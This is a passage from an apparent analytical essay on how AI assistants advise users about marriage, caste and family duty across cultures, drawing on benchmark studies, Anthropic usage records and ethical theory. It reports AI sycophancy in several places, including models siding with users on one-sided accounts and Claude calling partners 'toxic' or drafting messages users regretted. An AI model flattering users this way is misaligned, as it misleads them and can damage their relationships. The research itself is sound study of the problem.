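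In the to-do lists, married people had the highest scores in both language families (0.206 in Indo-Aryan languages and 0.150 in Dravidian ones), often because of favourable words. Single people usually came second, with 0.173 in the Indo-Aryan lists, and the words about them were more often negative. The most distinctive words differed little between the language families. In the stories, they were "love" and "happy" for married Hindu men, "lonely" for single men and "isolate" for single Muslim mothers. For divorced and widowed women, they included "lose" and "home".

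The results on childlessness were much weaker. In the Indo-Aryan to-do lists, people without children scored 0.181, practically the same as the 0.179 for people with many children. In the Dravidian lists, people with many children scored slightly higher than the others. The word list also missed some stereotypes. One Telugu text described a childless divorced man as someone expected to have few interests, but the list's terms about childlessness came from research on women.

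The largest difference was between the sexes. Women scored 0.307 in the Indo-Aryan to-do lists and men scored 0.043. Words such as "housewife" and "chore" appeared for women. A word count doesn't distinguish between "clean" as a stereotype and "clean" as an ordinary list item, but the requests were identical apart from the person described. Rinki and colleagues connect the higher Indo-Aryan scores to purdah, the practice of secluding or veiling women, which is more common where people speak those languages. They did not test this explanation, and differences in translation or the model's fluency could also have contributed.

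The researchers then asked the model to remove bias from its own texts. A general request lowered the average score of Dravidian to-do lists from 0.125 to 0.109, and a request that named gender, religion, marital status and children lowered it to 0.100. In the Indo-Aryan lists, the detailed request lowered the score only from 0.177 to 0.174, which could be chance. The model, mT0-xxl, dates from 2022 and is far weaker than today's assistants, so these results are poor evidence about them. The results also come from stories and lists, and a model that writes a stereotyped story might still give a single woman sensible advice.

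### Uncle and niece marriage in South India

Marriage rules also vary between regions, so a model that tries to follow "Indian culture" may apply one region's rule to another. Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025), in *Through the Prism of Culture*, tested five models on twelve cases about local customs. In one case, a Hindu student from northern India visits Tamil Nadu and Kerala and sees a man marry his niece. The student believes that Hinduism forbids this and asks whether to report the marriage as a prohibited act.

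Hindu custom generally prohibits marriage between close relatives, but many South Indian castes accept a woman's marriage to her mother's brother, and some prefer it. The researchers therefore counted "not prohibited" as correct. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose that answer, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Mixtral did not.

Across the twelve cases, the models chose the right answer in four to ten and explained it correctly in only two to five. Adding a reminder about the local custom raised Llama's correct answers from seven to eleven, but the reminders contained strong hints. The one for this case mentioned uncle-niece marriages in South India, a detail that a student who did not know the custom could not have added.

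All five models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the case with current ones. The nearest later test, *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), covers everyday customs in five Indian regions. The researchers asked five people in each region the same questions and kept a region's answer if at least four of them agreed. Of the 132 questions with an agreed answer in every region, only 39.4% had the same answer in all five.

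Eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave fully correct answers to 13% to 21% of the questions when told the region. Most of the other answers were partly right, and in a sample of 100 such answers from Claude, the usual fault was extra detail. The multiple-choice results are more worrying because, when the question did not name a region, the models chose the Central Indian answer 25% to 46% more often than expected and the North Indian answer 14% to 32% more often.

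Newer models therefore still tend to treat northern and central India as the standard for the whole country. That makes mistakes about South Indian marriage plausible, but the test did not cover marriage or family. Another benchmark, *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), has models use Hindi, Tamil and Korean words for relatives in wedding invitations and birthday greetings, but it does not test whether they know who may marry whom.

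Knowing the custom is also not enough to give good advice. A visiting student could reasonably write "not prohibited" in a report, but if the niece herself asked whether to marry her uncle, that answer would leave out what matters most, which is whether she wants to and whether she could refuse.

The problem is clearer in a case about the Kotas, a small community in the Nilgiri Hills. According to Chhikara and colleagues, who drew partly on a 1938 ethnography, each Kota brother has a right to sexual relations with another brother's wife. The researchers took the culturally aware answer to be that a wife's relations with other men are permissible. It may well be right that nobody should punish her. But the case leaves out whether she can refuse, and the brothers' rights under the custom cannot stand in for her consent.

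### Minorities within minorities

Political philosophers have long discussed "internal minorities", meaning people with little power inside a group that itself seeks respect from outsiders. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin argued that feminism and multiculturalism conflict more than people recognise. If a state defers to a group's customs, it may in practice defer to the men who decide what those customs are. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) agreed that the conflict exists but sided with toleration.

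Herr, in *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism*, points to women who strongly defend their own cultures against outside critics. An assistant should therefore not assume that a woman who accepts a family custom needs rescuing from it. Herr also discusses legal scholar Ayelet Shachar's "paradox of multicultural vulnerability", in which measures that protect a group can leave its weaker members more vulnerable.

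These writers were concerned with states and minority groups, but a developer who adapts a model to a culture also has to decide whose version of the culture to use. That choice may leave out many people. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) distinguishes groups that are small in number from groups that lack power. Women, for example, can lack power without being few in number. In India, the official categories for disadvantaged castes and tribes cover 64% of the population, according to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025).

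Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, another older model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The stories overrepresented dominant castes and religions, even relative to their share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story helped only a little, and not consistently. A user who asked such a model to describe a typical Indian wedding would probably get a dominant group's wedding.

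Training a model to match a culture can make this worse. Suppose 70% of a country's people agree with a statement, 30% disagree, and nothing in the prompt shows which side a person is on. A model that always answers "agree" matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. One that answers "agree" 70% of the time and "disagree" otherwise matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A developer who rewards matching answers therefore teaches the model to ignore the minority.

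*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found this kind of narrowing after training six small models on World Values Survey answers and having them play people from 14 countries. The trained models matched real respondents more closely, but their answers became much less varied. People chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the models chose 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards. On trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models gave the same answer every time, and it was not the most common human answer.

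The study's main measure of diversity compares people from different countries, so it does not directly show what happens to a minority within one country. But a model that gives almost everyone the same answer cannot represent dissenters in any country. Larger models or other training methods might do better.

Some research does not look for minorities within a country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses "minority alignment" to mean training that reflects a particular country's point of view. Because the "minority" is the whole country, a model could succeed for India while failing Dalits.

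### The danger of leaving out local consequences

An assistant that ignores local hierarchies can also put the user at risk. In another case from Chhikara and colleagues, a mechanic in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman from his own village and caste without upsetting anyone in his community. All five models approved of the match. But villagers of the same caste there often belong to the same gotra, a group who believe they share an ancestor, and custom requires them to marry outside the village. The advice therefore failed by the man's own standard of keeping his neighbours' approval.

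Naik and colleagues note that couples from castes far apart in the hierarchy have faced expulsion from their communities and honour killings, in which relatives murder someone for supposedly shaming the family. A Brahmin woman who asks how to tell her parents about her Dalit boyfriend needs to consider that danger before she speaks to them. An assistant that avoided discussing caste to be fair would leave her less safe.

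The assistant can discuss the danger while telling her plainly that her boyfriend's caste does not make him a worse match. It could then ask how her relatives have treated similar couples and whether she depends on them for money or housing. If she has reason to fear violence, it could help her find somewhere safe to stay before she tells them. Unlike the matchmaking ratings, this approach separates how her relatives might react from whether he is a good match.

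Matchmaking services need a stricter rule because they rank people who are not part of the conversation. Naik and colleagues reject both using caste to personalise recommendations and simply hiding it from the model. Hiding it is not enough, because names and places can also reveal caste. The researchers suggest that platforms keep caste out of rankings and check that a candidate's score stays the same when only the caste changes. A value floor is a minimum commitment, such as equal treatment, that a model keeps in every culture. It would support this rule for rankings, but it would not settle how strongly to warn the woman.

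An assistant that mentioned honour killings to every mixed-caste couple could frighten some of them out of marriages their families would have accepted. The way the woman's parents reacted when a cousin married outside the caste would be better evidence of a couple's risk than any national statistic.

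## Records of real use and studies of users

Most of the evidence so far comes from messages that researchers wrote or borrowed to test models. Records of real conversations show what people ask and how assistants reply, and experiments with users show how the advice affects them. These studies contain little direct evidence about culture, but they measure how readily assistants side with the user, a tendency that was indistinguishable from individualism in the ten-country audit.

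### Personal guidance on Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from the company's consumer website in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and an automated classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Each conversation was counted only under its main topic, so a question about taking a job abroad while a parent is frail may be counted under careers.

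Another classifier tested for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships therefore made up about a third of the sycophantic ones, and the rate for all other topics together was about 7%. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

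Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic names this as one reason for the high rate in relationship advice, but on these figures the extra pushback adds only

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) = 0.54 percentage points.

The gap between relationships and other topics is about 18 points. Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship conversations, though the published figures do not show this. One-sided accounts are a likelier cause, since the assistant usually hears from only one member of a couple or family. The measure also creates part of the link with pushback, because Claude can give way to a challenge only if the user makes one.

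Anthropic's post doesn't break down the 25% by country, language or culture, so the rate could differ greatly between users in Jakarta and Chicago. The grader was also a Claude model, and staff checked only a small share of its results by hand.

### Retraining Claude to hold its position

Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Staff identified the kinds of pushback that tend to make Claude give in, such as criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and created invented relationship scenarios that included them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles.

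Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave each model part of a conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. This makes it harder for the model to change course, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and the rate also fell across guidance conversations as a whole.

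This doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose conversations that had already gone wrong. As the company acknowledges, it also can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models.

Training a model not to give way when users push back could make its advice worse for users whose families do not fit its assumptions. Suppose Claude advises a woman to tell her parents plainly that she won't marry the man they have proposed. She replies that her uncle arranged the introduction, her father is ill, and nobody in her family refuses an elder to his face. She has criticised Claude's first assessment and supplied a lot of one-sided detail, the patterns Anthropic trained against. But she has also given Claude better information, so it should change its advice about how to refuse.

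In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is mildly reassuring, because the newer model used what the user had told it without giving in. The published results do not show whether it does this equally well when the information concerns family custom.

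### Values and verdicts in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, counted the values expressed in Claude's replies. It took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies required significant interpretation. A Claude model labelled the values in them, producing 3,307 different labels. The most common were about good service, such as "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9%). In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were strongly over-represented. "Filial piety", a traditional term for duty to one's parents, was among the three-quarters of labels that each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

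It would be easy to conclude that Claude prefers boundaries to duty, but the statistics do not support that. Huang and colleagues measured over-representation with an adjusted residual,

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √[*E* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)],

where *O* is how often a value appears with a topic, *E* is how often it would appear there if values and topics were unrelated, and *p* and *q* are the shares of the data with that value and that topic. They treated results above 4.33 as significant. Suppose that 10,000 of 300,000 conversations are about relationships, and that a value appears in 1% of all conversations, so *E* is 100. If the value appears in 300 of the relationship conversations, *r* is about 20, even though 97% of those conversations do not contain it.

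The rarity of "filial piety" is just as hard to interpret. The sample included many kinds of request, from marketing copy to fiction, and few users may have asked about their parents. Huang and colleagues also warn that short English labels may under-represent other cultures' ideas. If Claude urged a son to look after his father, the label might have been "elderly welfare", another label in the collection.

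Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that they might weaken users' judgment. They looked for replies that could give users false beliefs and for users who let Claude make their moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% in those about software development.

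In some severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave or block them. The users appeared to accept these verdicts without much thought. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

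These case descriptions come from summaries that Claude wrote, which protects users' privacy but adds another source of error. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that such summaries can overstate problems, especially when the model has to name a fault in every conversation. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk by first grading the conversations on a scale that included "none".

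The paper's standard is whether users' beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions fit their own values. This is easier to apply across cultures than a fixed list of good values. By this standard, a woman who accepts a match because she trusts her parents' judgment has lost nothing, but a woman who cuts off her parents because Claude called them toxic may have lost something. But the paper also says that each person must discover their values for themselves, which describes some people better than others and fits poorly with families who work out together what matters.

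### Experiments on agreeable advice

Unlike usage records, experiments can show what would have happened if the assistant had disagreed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was wrong. The top comment on each of these posts blamed the poster, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. On open-ended requests for advice, they endorsed users' actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

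The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read an AI reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a modified GPT-4o over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a critical version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and rated the replies 9% higher in quality. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the version published in *Science* had more than 2,400 participants and reached similar conclusions.

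These effects come from comparing two extremes. The researchers instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people softening after criticism rather than hardening after praise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, compared with a conversation with the neutral AI, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. This does not contradict the other study, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. But it is a reason not to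 assume that one agreeable conversation turns a daughter against her parents.

Repeated use of a sycophantic AI slightly lowered people's satisfaction with real-life social contact. Ibrahim and colleagues had Americans discuss personal topics with an AI every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

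User satisfaction is weak evidence that advice is good. Manchanda, Moharir and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, showed 102 Americans advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on one hypothetical romantic problem. Average satisfaction was 4.24 out of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.15 for GPT-5. The participants had no stake in the problem and saw no human advice for comparison.

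The study also reports that attitudes to language models improved from 3.68 to 3.91 after people read the advice. Elsewhere it gives starting averages of 4.91 for men and 4.98 for women. All but three participants were men or women, so those averages cannot be on the same scale as 3.68.

### Whether Reddit is a fair yardstick

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers, which came from Reddit and professional columnists, probably reflect American norms. This hardly matters for some posts. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, which people in most societies would probably disapprove of. It matters more for family obligations. Suppose a man has been sending a third of his pay to his parents without telling his wife, and Reddit's readers blame him. A response that cleared him would count as sycophantic, although many people in a country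 with a strong sense of filial duty might agree with it.

The test can also miss flattery, an error that is harder to notice. Suppose a son moves abroad, leaves his frail mother with his sister and asks on Reddit whether he was wrong. If readers say he wasn't, his post never enters the test, because the researchers selected only posts in which readers blamed the poster. A model could praise him purely to please him, and the test would not detect it. The test therefore tends to catch flattery only when it conflicts with American opinion.

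Choosing only posts with a guilty verdict also makes every mistake look like sycophancy. A model that tossed a coin would clear half the posters, close to the 51% that the models averaged. That figure alone can't show whether the models were sycophantic or had poor judgment, though it doesn't mean they were guessing. A fairer test would also include posts with a not-guilty verdict and have people in several countries judge all the posts.

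### Telling sycophancy from cultural bias

Researchers can avoid relying on a consensus by showing a model the same conflict from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) does this with 1,000 pairs of stories based on the same Reddit forum. In one story, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a "much-needed night" out with colleagues. A model told both the teenager and the mother that they were not at fault.

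Klem and Peters count this as sycophancy because they think it requires inconsistent moral judgments, but it doesn't always. The models could only say whether the user was in the wrong, and a tired mother can deserve an evening out even if a hungry teenager is reasonably annoyed. The mother's version also includes a justification that the teenager's lacks. Still, unlike one-sided tests, two-sided tests can separate sycophancy from cultural bias. For example, the 27-year-old could ask whether to refuse the match, and her mother could separately ask whether to keep pressing her to accept.

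| The assistant's habit | Advice to the daughter | Advice to the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with whoever asks | Refuse | Keep pressing |
| Puts the individual first | Refuse | Stop pressing |
| Puts the family first | Accept | Keep pressing |

A sycophantic assistant and an individualist one would both side with the daughter, so we can only distinguish them by looking at the mother's conversation. Totals from usage records can mislead for the same reason. If adult children wrote 80% of the messages about family conflicts and an assistant agreed with everyone, 80% of its advice would favour the child. The assistant would look strongly individualist in the records even if it had no cultural preference.

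An assistant can also take sides by accepting the user's framing, even if it gives no verdict. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that eight older models accepted the framing in 90% of replies to open-ended questions, compared with 60% for human advisers. A daughter who asks how to handle her controlling parents will probably get tips that assume they are controlling, and her mother could get equally helpful tips for handling a stubborn daughter.

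AI assistants seem to respond more to the stance a user implies than to the grammar of the message. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Ateneo de Manila in the Philippines, turned 300 romantic problems into 2,400 messages for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Whether a message was a statement, question or command made no systematic difference, but presupposing that the user was right had a stronger influence. After the user asked "Are you sure?", both models became more likely to accept the user's premises and moral position, though Gemini's support for the moral position grew much less. The study limited replies to 100 tokens, or well under 100 words, which left little room for the other person's side.

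A model's answers can also depend on how people access it. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on their consumer websites and through programming interfaces. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the programming interface. DeepSeek did so less often on its website (43.0% of pairs) than through the programming interface (82.3%). They suggest that DeepSeek's consistency on its website may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. Culture alone can't explain it, because the same model was far less consistent through the programming interface. These differences add to the doubt about whether the ten-country audit's scores apply to the apps.

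Some measures of sycophancy may favour one culture's manners. Klem and Peters count softened criticism as sycophantic, although they accept that it can be ordinary politeness. Won and Hu found that models recommended confrontation less often in Korean and other languages. A measure that gives better scores to blunt answers could rate such advice as more sycophantic even when the advice is sound. *Alignment Without Understanding* offers an untested theory that collectivist settings may encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty.

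Deciding when adapting to a user's values becomes flattery also requires a value judgment. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for replies that excessively mirror a user's worldview, and acknowledges that "excessive" is a normative judgment. If a woman says her family's good name matters to her, taking that seriously is part of advising her well. But it would be sycophantic for an assistant to agree that this obliges her to marry only because she seemed to want to hear it.

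### Reported cases and what users did next

In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a difficult family dispute. The reply was fluent, but it told him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin considers this American advice written in Indonesian. The story is second-hand, and it is better evidence of how the advice struck one Indonesian user than of why ChatGPT gave it, since an assistant that simply took its user's side might have answered the same way.

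Barkin also tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on *malu*, an Indonesian word for shame that includes an awareness of one's place among other people. The models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as an individual emotion when it appeared in a scenario. One typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence. If a woman's refusal would embarrass her whole household, this advice would wrongly treat a problem between relatives as a lack of confidence.

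An American case shows that giving an AI assistant both people's words may not be enough to get a balanced answer. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said*, an NPR reporter describes recording a tense conversation with her boyfriend and giving ChatGPT the transcript. ChatGPT portrayed her as the one doing the emotional work. It gave an answer she found accurate only after she told it to avoid blame and asked what was missing on her own side.

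Usage records can help show how common such advice is, which individual stories can't, but they end when the conversation does. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as relatives, friends or professionals, but it could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked otherwise. A transcript also doesn't show whether a user described her parents fairly or whether she married the man she asked about.

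The records are especially limited for research on culture. Claude's users are not representative of any population. To protect privacy, Anthropic's tool drops groups with too few users or conversations, and the company plans to raise the minimum substantially. A dilemma that is common in one small community could therefore be missing from the results. Each study also draws a new sample instead of following the same people over time.

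Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. For family decisions, those interviews would need to happen months or years later. They would also need to include relatives, because the user's account alone would be as one-sided as the one the user gave the assistant.

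## Principles proposed for advice across cultures

Audits and usage records show what advice assistants give, but not what an assistant ought to tell the 27-year-old whose parents have proposed a match. That depends on whose standards the assistant should apply. Philosophers, counsellors and AI researchers have proposed basing the advice on human rights, the norms of her community, her own considered values, her relationships, or the counsellor's trained habit of not imposing values on a client.

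### Human rights

Human rights law would give every user the same basic standards. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, complain that Anthropic's written principles for Claude rely on words such as "harm" and "ethical" without defining them. They recommend starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because many governments negotiated its vocabulary.

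The article on marriage in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the family as well as consent. *For Better, For Worse* (Brueggemann and Newman, 2014) reprints the full article, whose last paragraph calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society" and entitles it to protection. An assistant advising an adult daughter would leave out the part her parents might cite if it quoted only the line about consent. The two parts are compatible, because protecting the family doesn't give parents the power to choose for her.

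Critics have long called these standards Western. While the United Nations was drafting the declaration, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) asked how it could apply to everyone without simply listing the values of Western Europe and America. Colonial powers had spent generations telling other peoples that their ways of life were inferior, and the anthropologists feared that a universal list would do the same.

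Defenders can reply that non-Western governments helped write the rules on marriage. When a UN General Assembly committee debated the marriage convention in 1961, India and Congo (Leopoldville) proposed changes to the article on consent. One of India's proposals was only to replace "the authority" with "any authority", so this is better evidence of participation than of deep influence. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that cultural rights are themselves part of international human rights law. Both a woman who wants an arranged marriage and a woman who doesn't can therefore appeal to human rights.

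The American Anthropological Association also changed its position. Its members adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* in 1999, and its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* reaffirmed the declaration's principles while warning that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation on another. Governments still disagree about the details. Bangladesh joined the *Convention on consent to marriage, minimum age for marriage and registration of marriages* with a reservation that left the validity of child marriages to the personal laws of its religious communities, and Finland objected that this cast doubt on Bangladesh's commitment to the convention.

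A more practical limitation is that appealing to rights resolves few of the questions people ask. The 27-year-old has an equal right to accept or refuse the match, and she wants to know which to do.

### Deference to local norms

The 1947 statement also makes a classic case for deference. It argues that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals means respecting cultures. It adds that nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures, and that moral standards are relative to the culture they come from. Melville Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity, but readers later took it for the association's official view.

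*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies a modern version of the argument to AI. The researchers reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, held together by courts, customs and compromise, and want each community to shape the norms of the AI systems it uses. They also borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, such as a particular community's ideas of honour and duty, and "thin" principles, such as preventing harm. In their view, developers who try to write down only thin principles bring in their own thick ones. For example, a developer might write "respect free choice" while picturing someone who chooses alone.

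The difficulty is deciding which community counts. The 27-year-old belongs to a country, a religion, a family and perhaps a group of university friends, and these may disagree about whether she can refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* points out that choosing the relevant group is a moral decision. It also questions whether a dissident is wrong merely for challenging her society's standards, especially if a few powerful members had the most say in setting them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, many critics think relativism's most serious problem is that it would make sexist practices right wherever people approve of them.

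Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". Communities would customise their systems within limits set by the wider society, some of which would rule out extreme acts. This is a reasonable answer, but it means someone other than the community must set the limits. Herskovits, who had a similar problem, hoped that a people's underlying values would restrain an oppressive government. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) treat that passage as a sign of how hard his position is to maintain.

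Deference can also affect how researchers grade answers. Under the criteria in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), an answer on a contested local topic can fail for touching on mainstream local taboos. Where refusing an elder is taboo, an assistant could fail for telling a woman she may refuse. An answer also fails under these criteria if it leaves out an important perspective without good reason, so a grader would have to decide which fault was worse.

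### The user's own considered values

An assistant could instead help the woman act on what she would want after thinking it through with accurate information. Sharma and colleagues used a similar standard when they looked for Claude users who had acted against their own values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes autonomy as the capacity for self-governance, which medicine protects by requiring a patient's consent.

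A user's considered values can differ from what pleases them at the time. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and that AI systems should learn what people would prefer if they knew the consequences. In the marriage case, an assistant could tell the woman that couples in arranged marriages often report loving each other, that her relatives' reaction is uncertain, and that withdrawing gets harder as the plans advance. It could then ask what she thinks.

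But her values may come from pressure. A woman who has heard since childhood that refusing is shameful might reflect for a month and still feel that she has to accept. An assistant that goes along with this may be helping the people who pressured her, but one that dismisses her view as conditioning fails to respect her autonomy, because it treats her as unable to know her own mind.

The assistant can help by asking her, "If your parents would be equally happy either way, what would you choose?" If she would refuse, fear of their disappointment is driving her decision. That doesn't prove she should refuse, because her parents' happiness may be among the things she values most. The assistant may also influence her answer. Van Nuenen notes that an adviser's stance affects which courses of action seem thinkable. An assistant that keeps asking about her feelings has already suggested that feelings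 matter most.

### Relational autonomy and Confucian role ethics

Relational autonomy is the view that people can choose freely within, and partly through, their ties and obligations to others. Feminist philosophers developed it in response to theories that idealized a person who chooses without depending on anyone. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022) quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's related criticism that Kantian and utilitarian ethics portray the self as an independent agent who should act without relying on others' guidance. On the relational view, a woman who asks her aunt what to do can still be deciding for herself, as long as she can disagree with her family without losing her place in it.

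Confucian role ethics, a term associated with the philosopher Roger Ames, goes further by treating people as made up of their roles. A daughter's duties come from being a daughter, and her father has duties to her in return. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises children to object gently when their parents are wrong, and to remain respectful if the parents don't listen. This gives the woman a duty-based reason to speak up, but less support for a final refusal than relational autonomy would.

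Confucius also said that fathers and sons should cover for each other, disagreeing with a duke who had praised a son for testifying that his father stole a sheep. Language models' answers seem closer to the duke's view. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models with 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Asked whether reporting the crime was right, every model had a median "yes" rate above 90%. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness, but their answers about what they would do themselves were nearer to their answers about what was right. The models can therefore describe family loyalty without recommending it. Reporting a crime is very different from choosing a husband, though, so this doesn't show how they weigh loyalty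 in marriage advice.

Roles also give some people more power than others. If a daughter's role is to yield and a father's is to decide, she may simply have a duty to yield under an ethics of roles. Its defenders can answer that a father who ignores his daughter's distress is failing in his own role. That answer works only if someone holds him to that role, which the assistant can't do directly because it is talking to his daughter.

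The assistant may also have a role in the family. In *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, people took family concerns to an AI system and acted on its interpretation at home. Families also set limits on how much relatives should confide in AI, rely on it or let it judge. Some parents might be hurt more by learning that their daughter had discussed them with a chatbot than by anything it told her.

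### Cultural humility in counselling

In 1998 the physicians Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García proposed "cultural humility" as an alternative to "cultural competence" in medical training. They wanted doctors to keep questioning their own assumptions and learn from each patient, because nobody can fully master a culture. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) applies the idea to chatbots, arguing that even a system that knew every culture could not tailor its advice to each person, because individuals are varied and contradictory. It suggests humility and tolerance instead of cultural mirroring, but leaves open what such a system would look like.

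The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* turns some of this into rules. Counsellors must know their own values and avoid imposing them, particularly when those values conflict with the client's goals. They may explore bringing in relatives or religious leaders only if this would help the client and the client consents. If they see several members of a family, they must make clear at the start who the client is. The association was revising its 2014 code in January 2026, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). The online text now also covers AI.

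The American Counseling Association's code bans imposing values, but it has values of its own, so a counsellor who follows it is not value-free. Its preamble lists respect for autonomy as a principle and explains it as "fostering the right to control the direction of one's life". The preamble also defines integrity as doing right out of belief rather than because one feels obligated, though many people would say that a son who looks after his father because he feels obligated has integrity. The preamble isn't purely individualist, since it also lists interdependence with the community as a virtue.

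Counsellors can reply that their rule concerns a counsellor's personal values, and that the profession publishes its shared values for clients to read. The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. A counsellor can notice that a client hesitates and raise the subject again the next week, while an assistant may get only one message. Wimmer and colleagues add that people trust professionals partly because a licensing body can revoke their licence, and there is no equivalent for Claude.

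### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want AI systems to serve people with different values often use three definitions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). In these definitions, *x* is a user's question and *y* is a possible answer.

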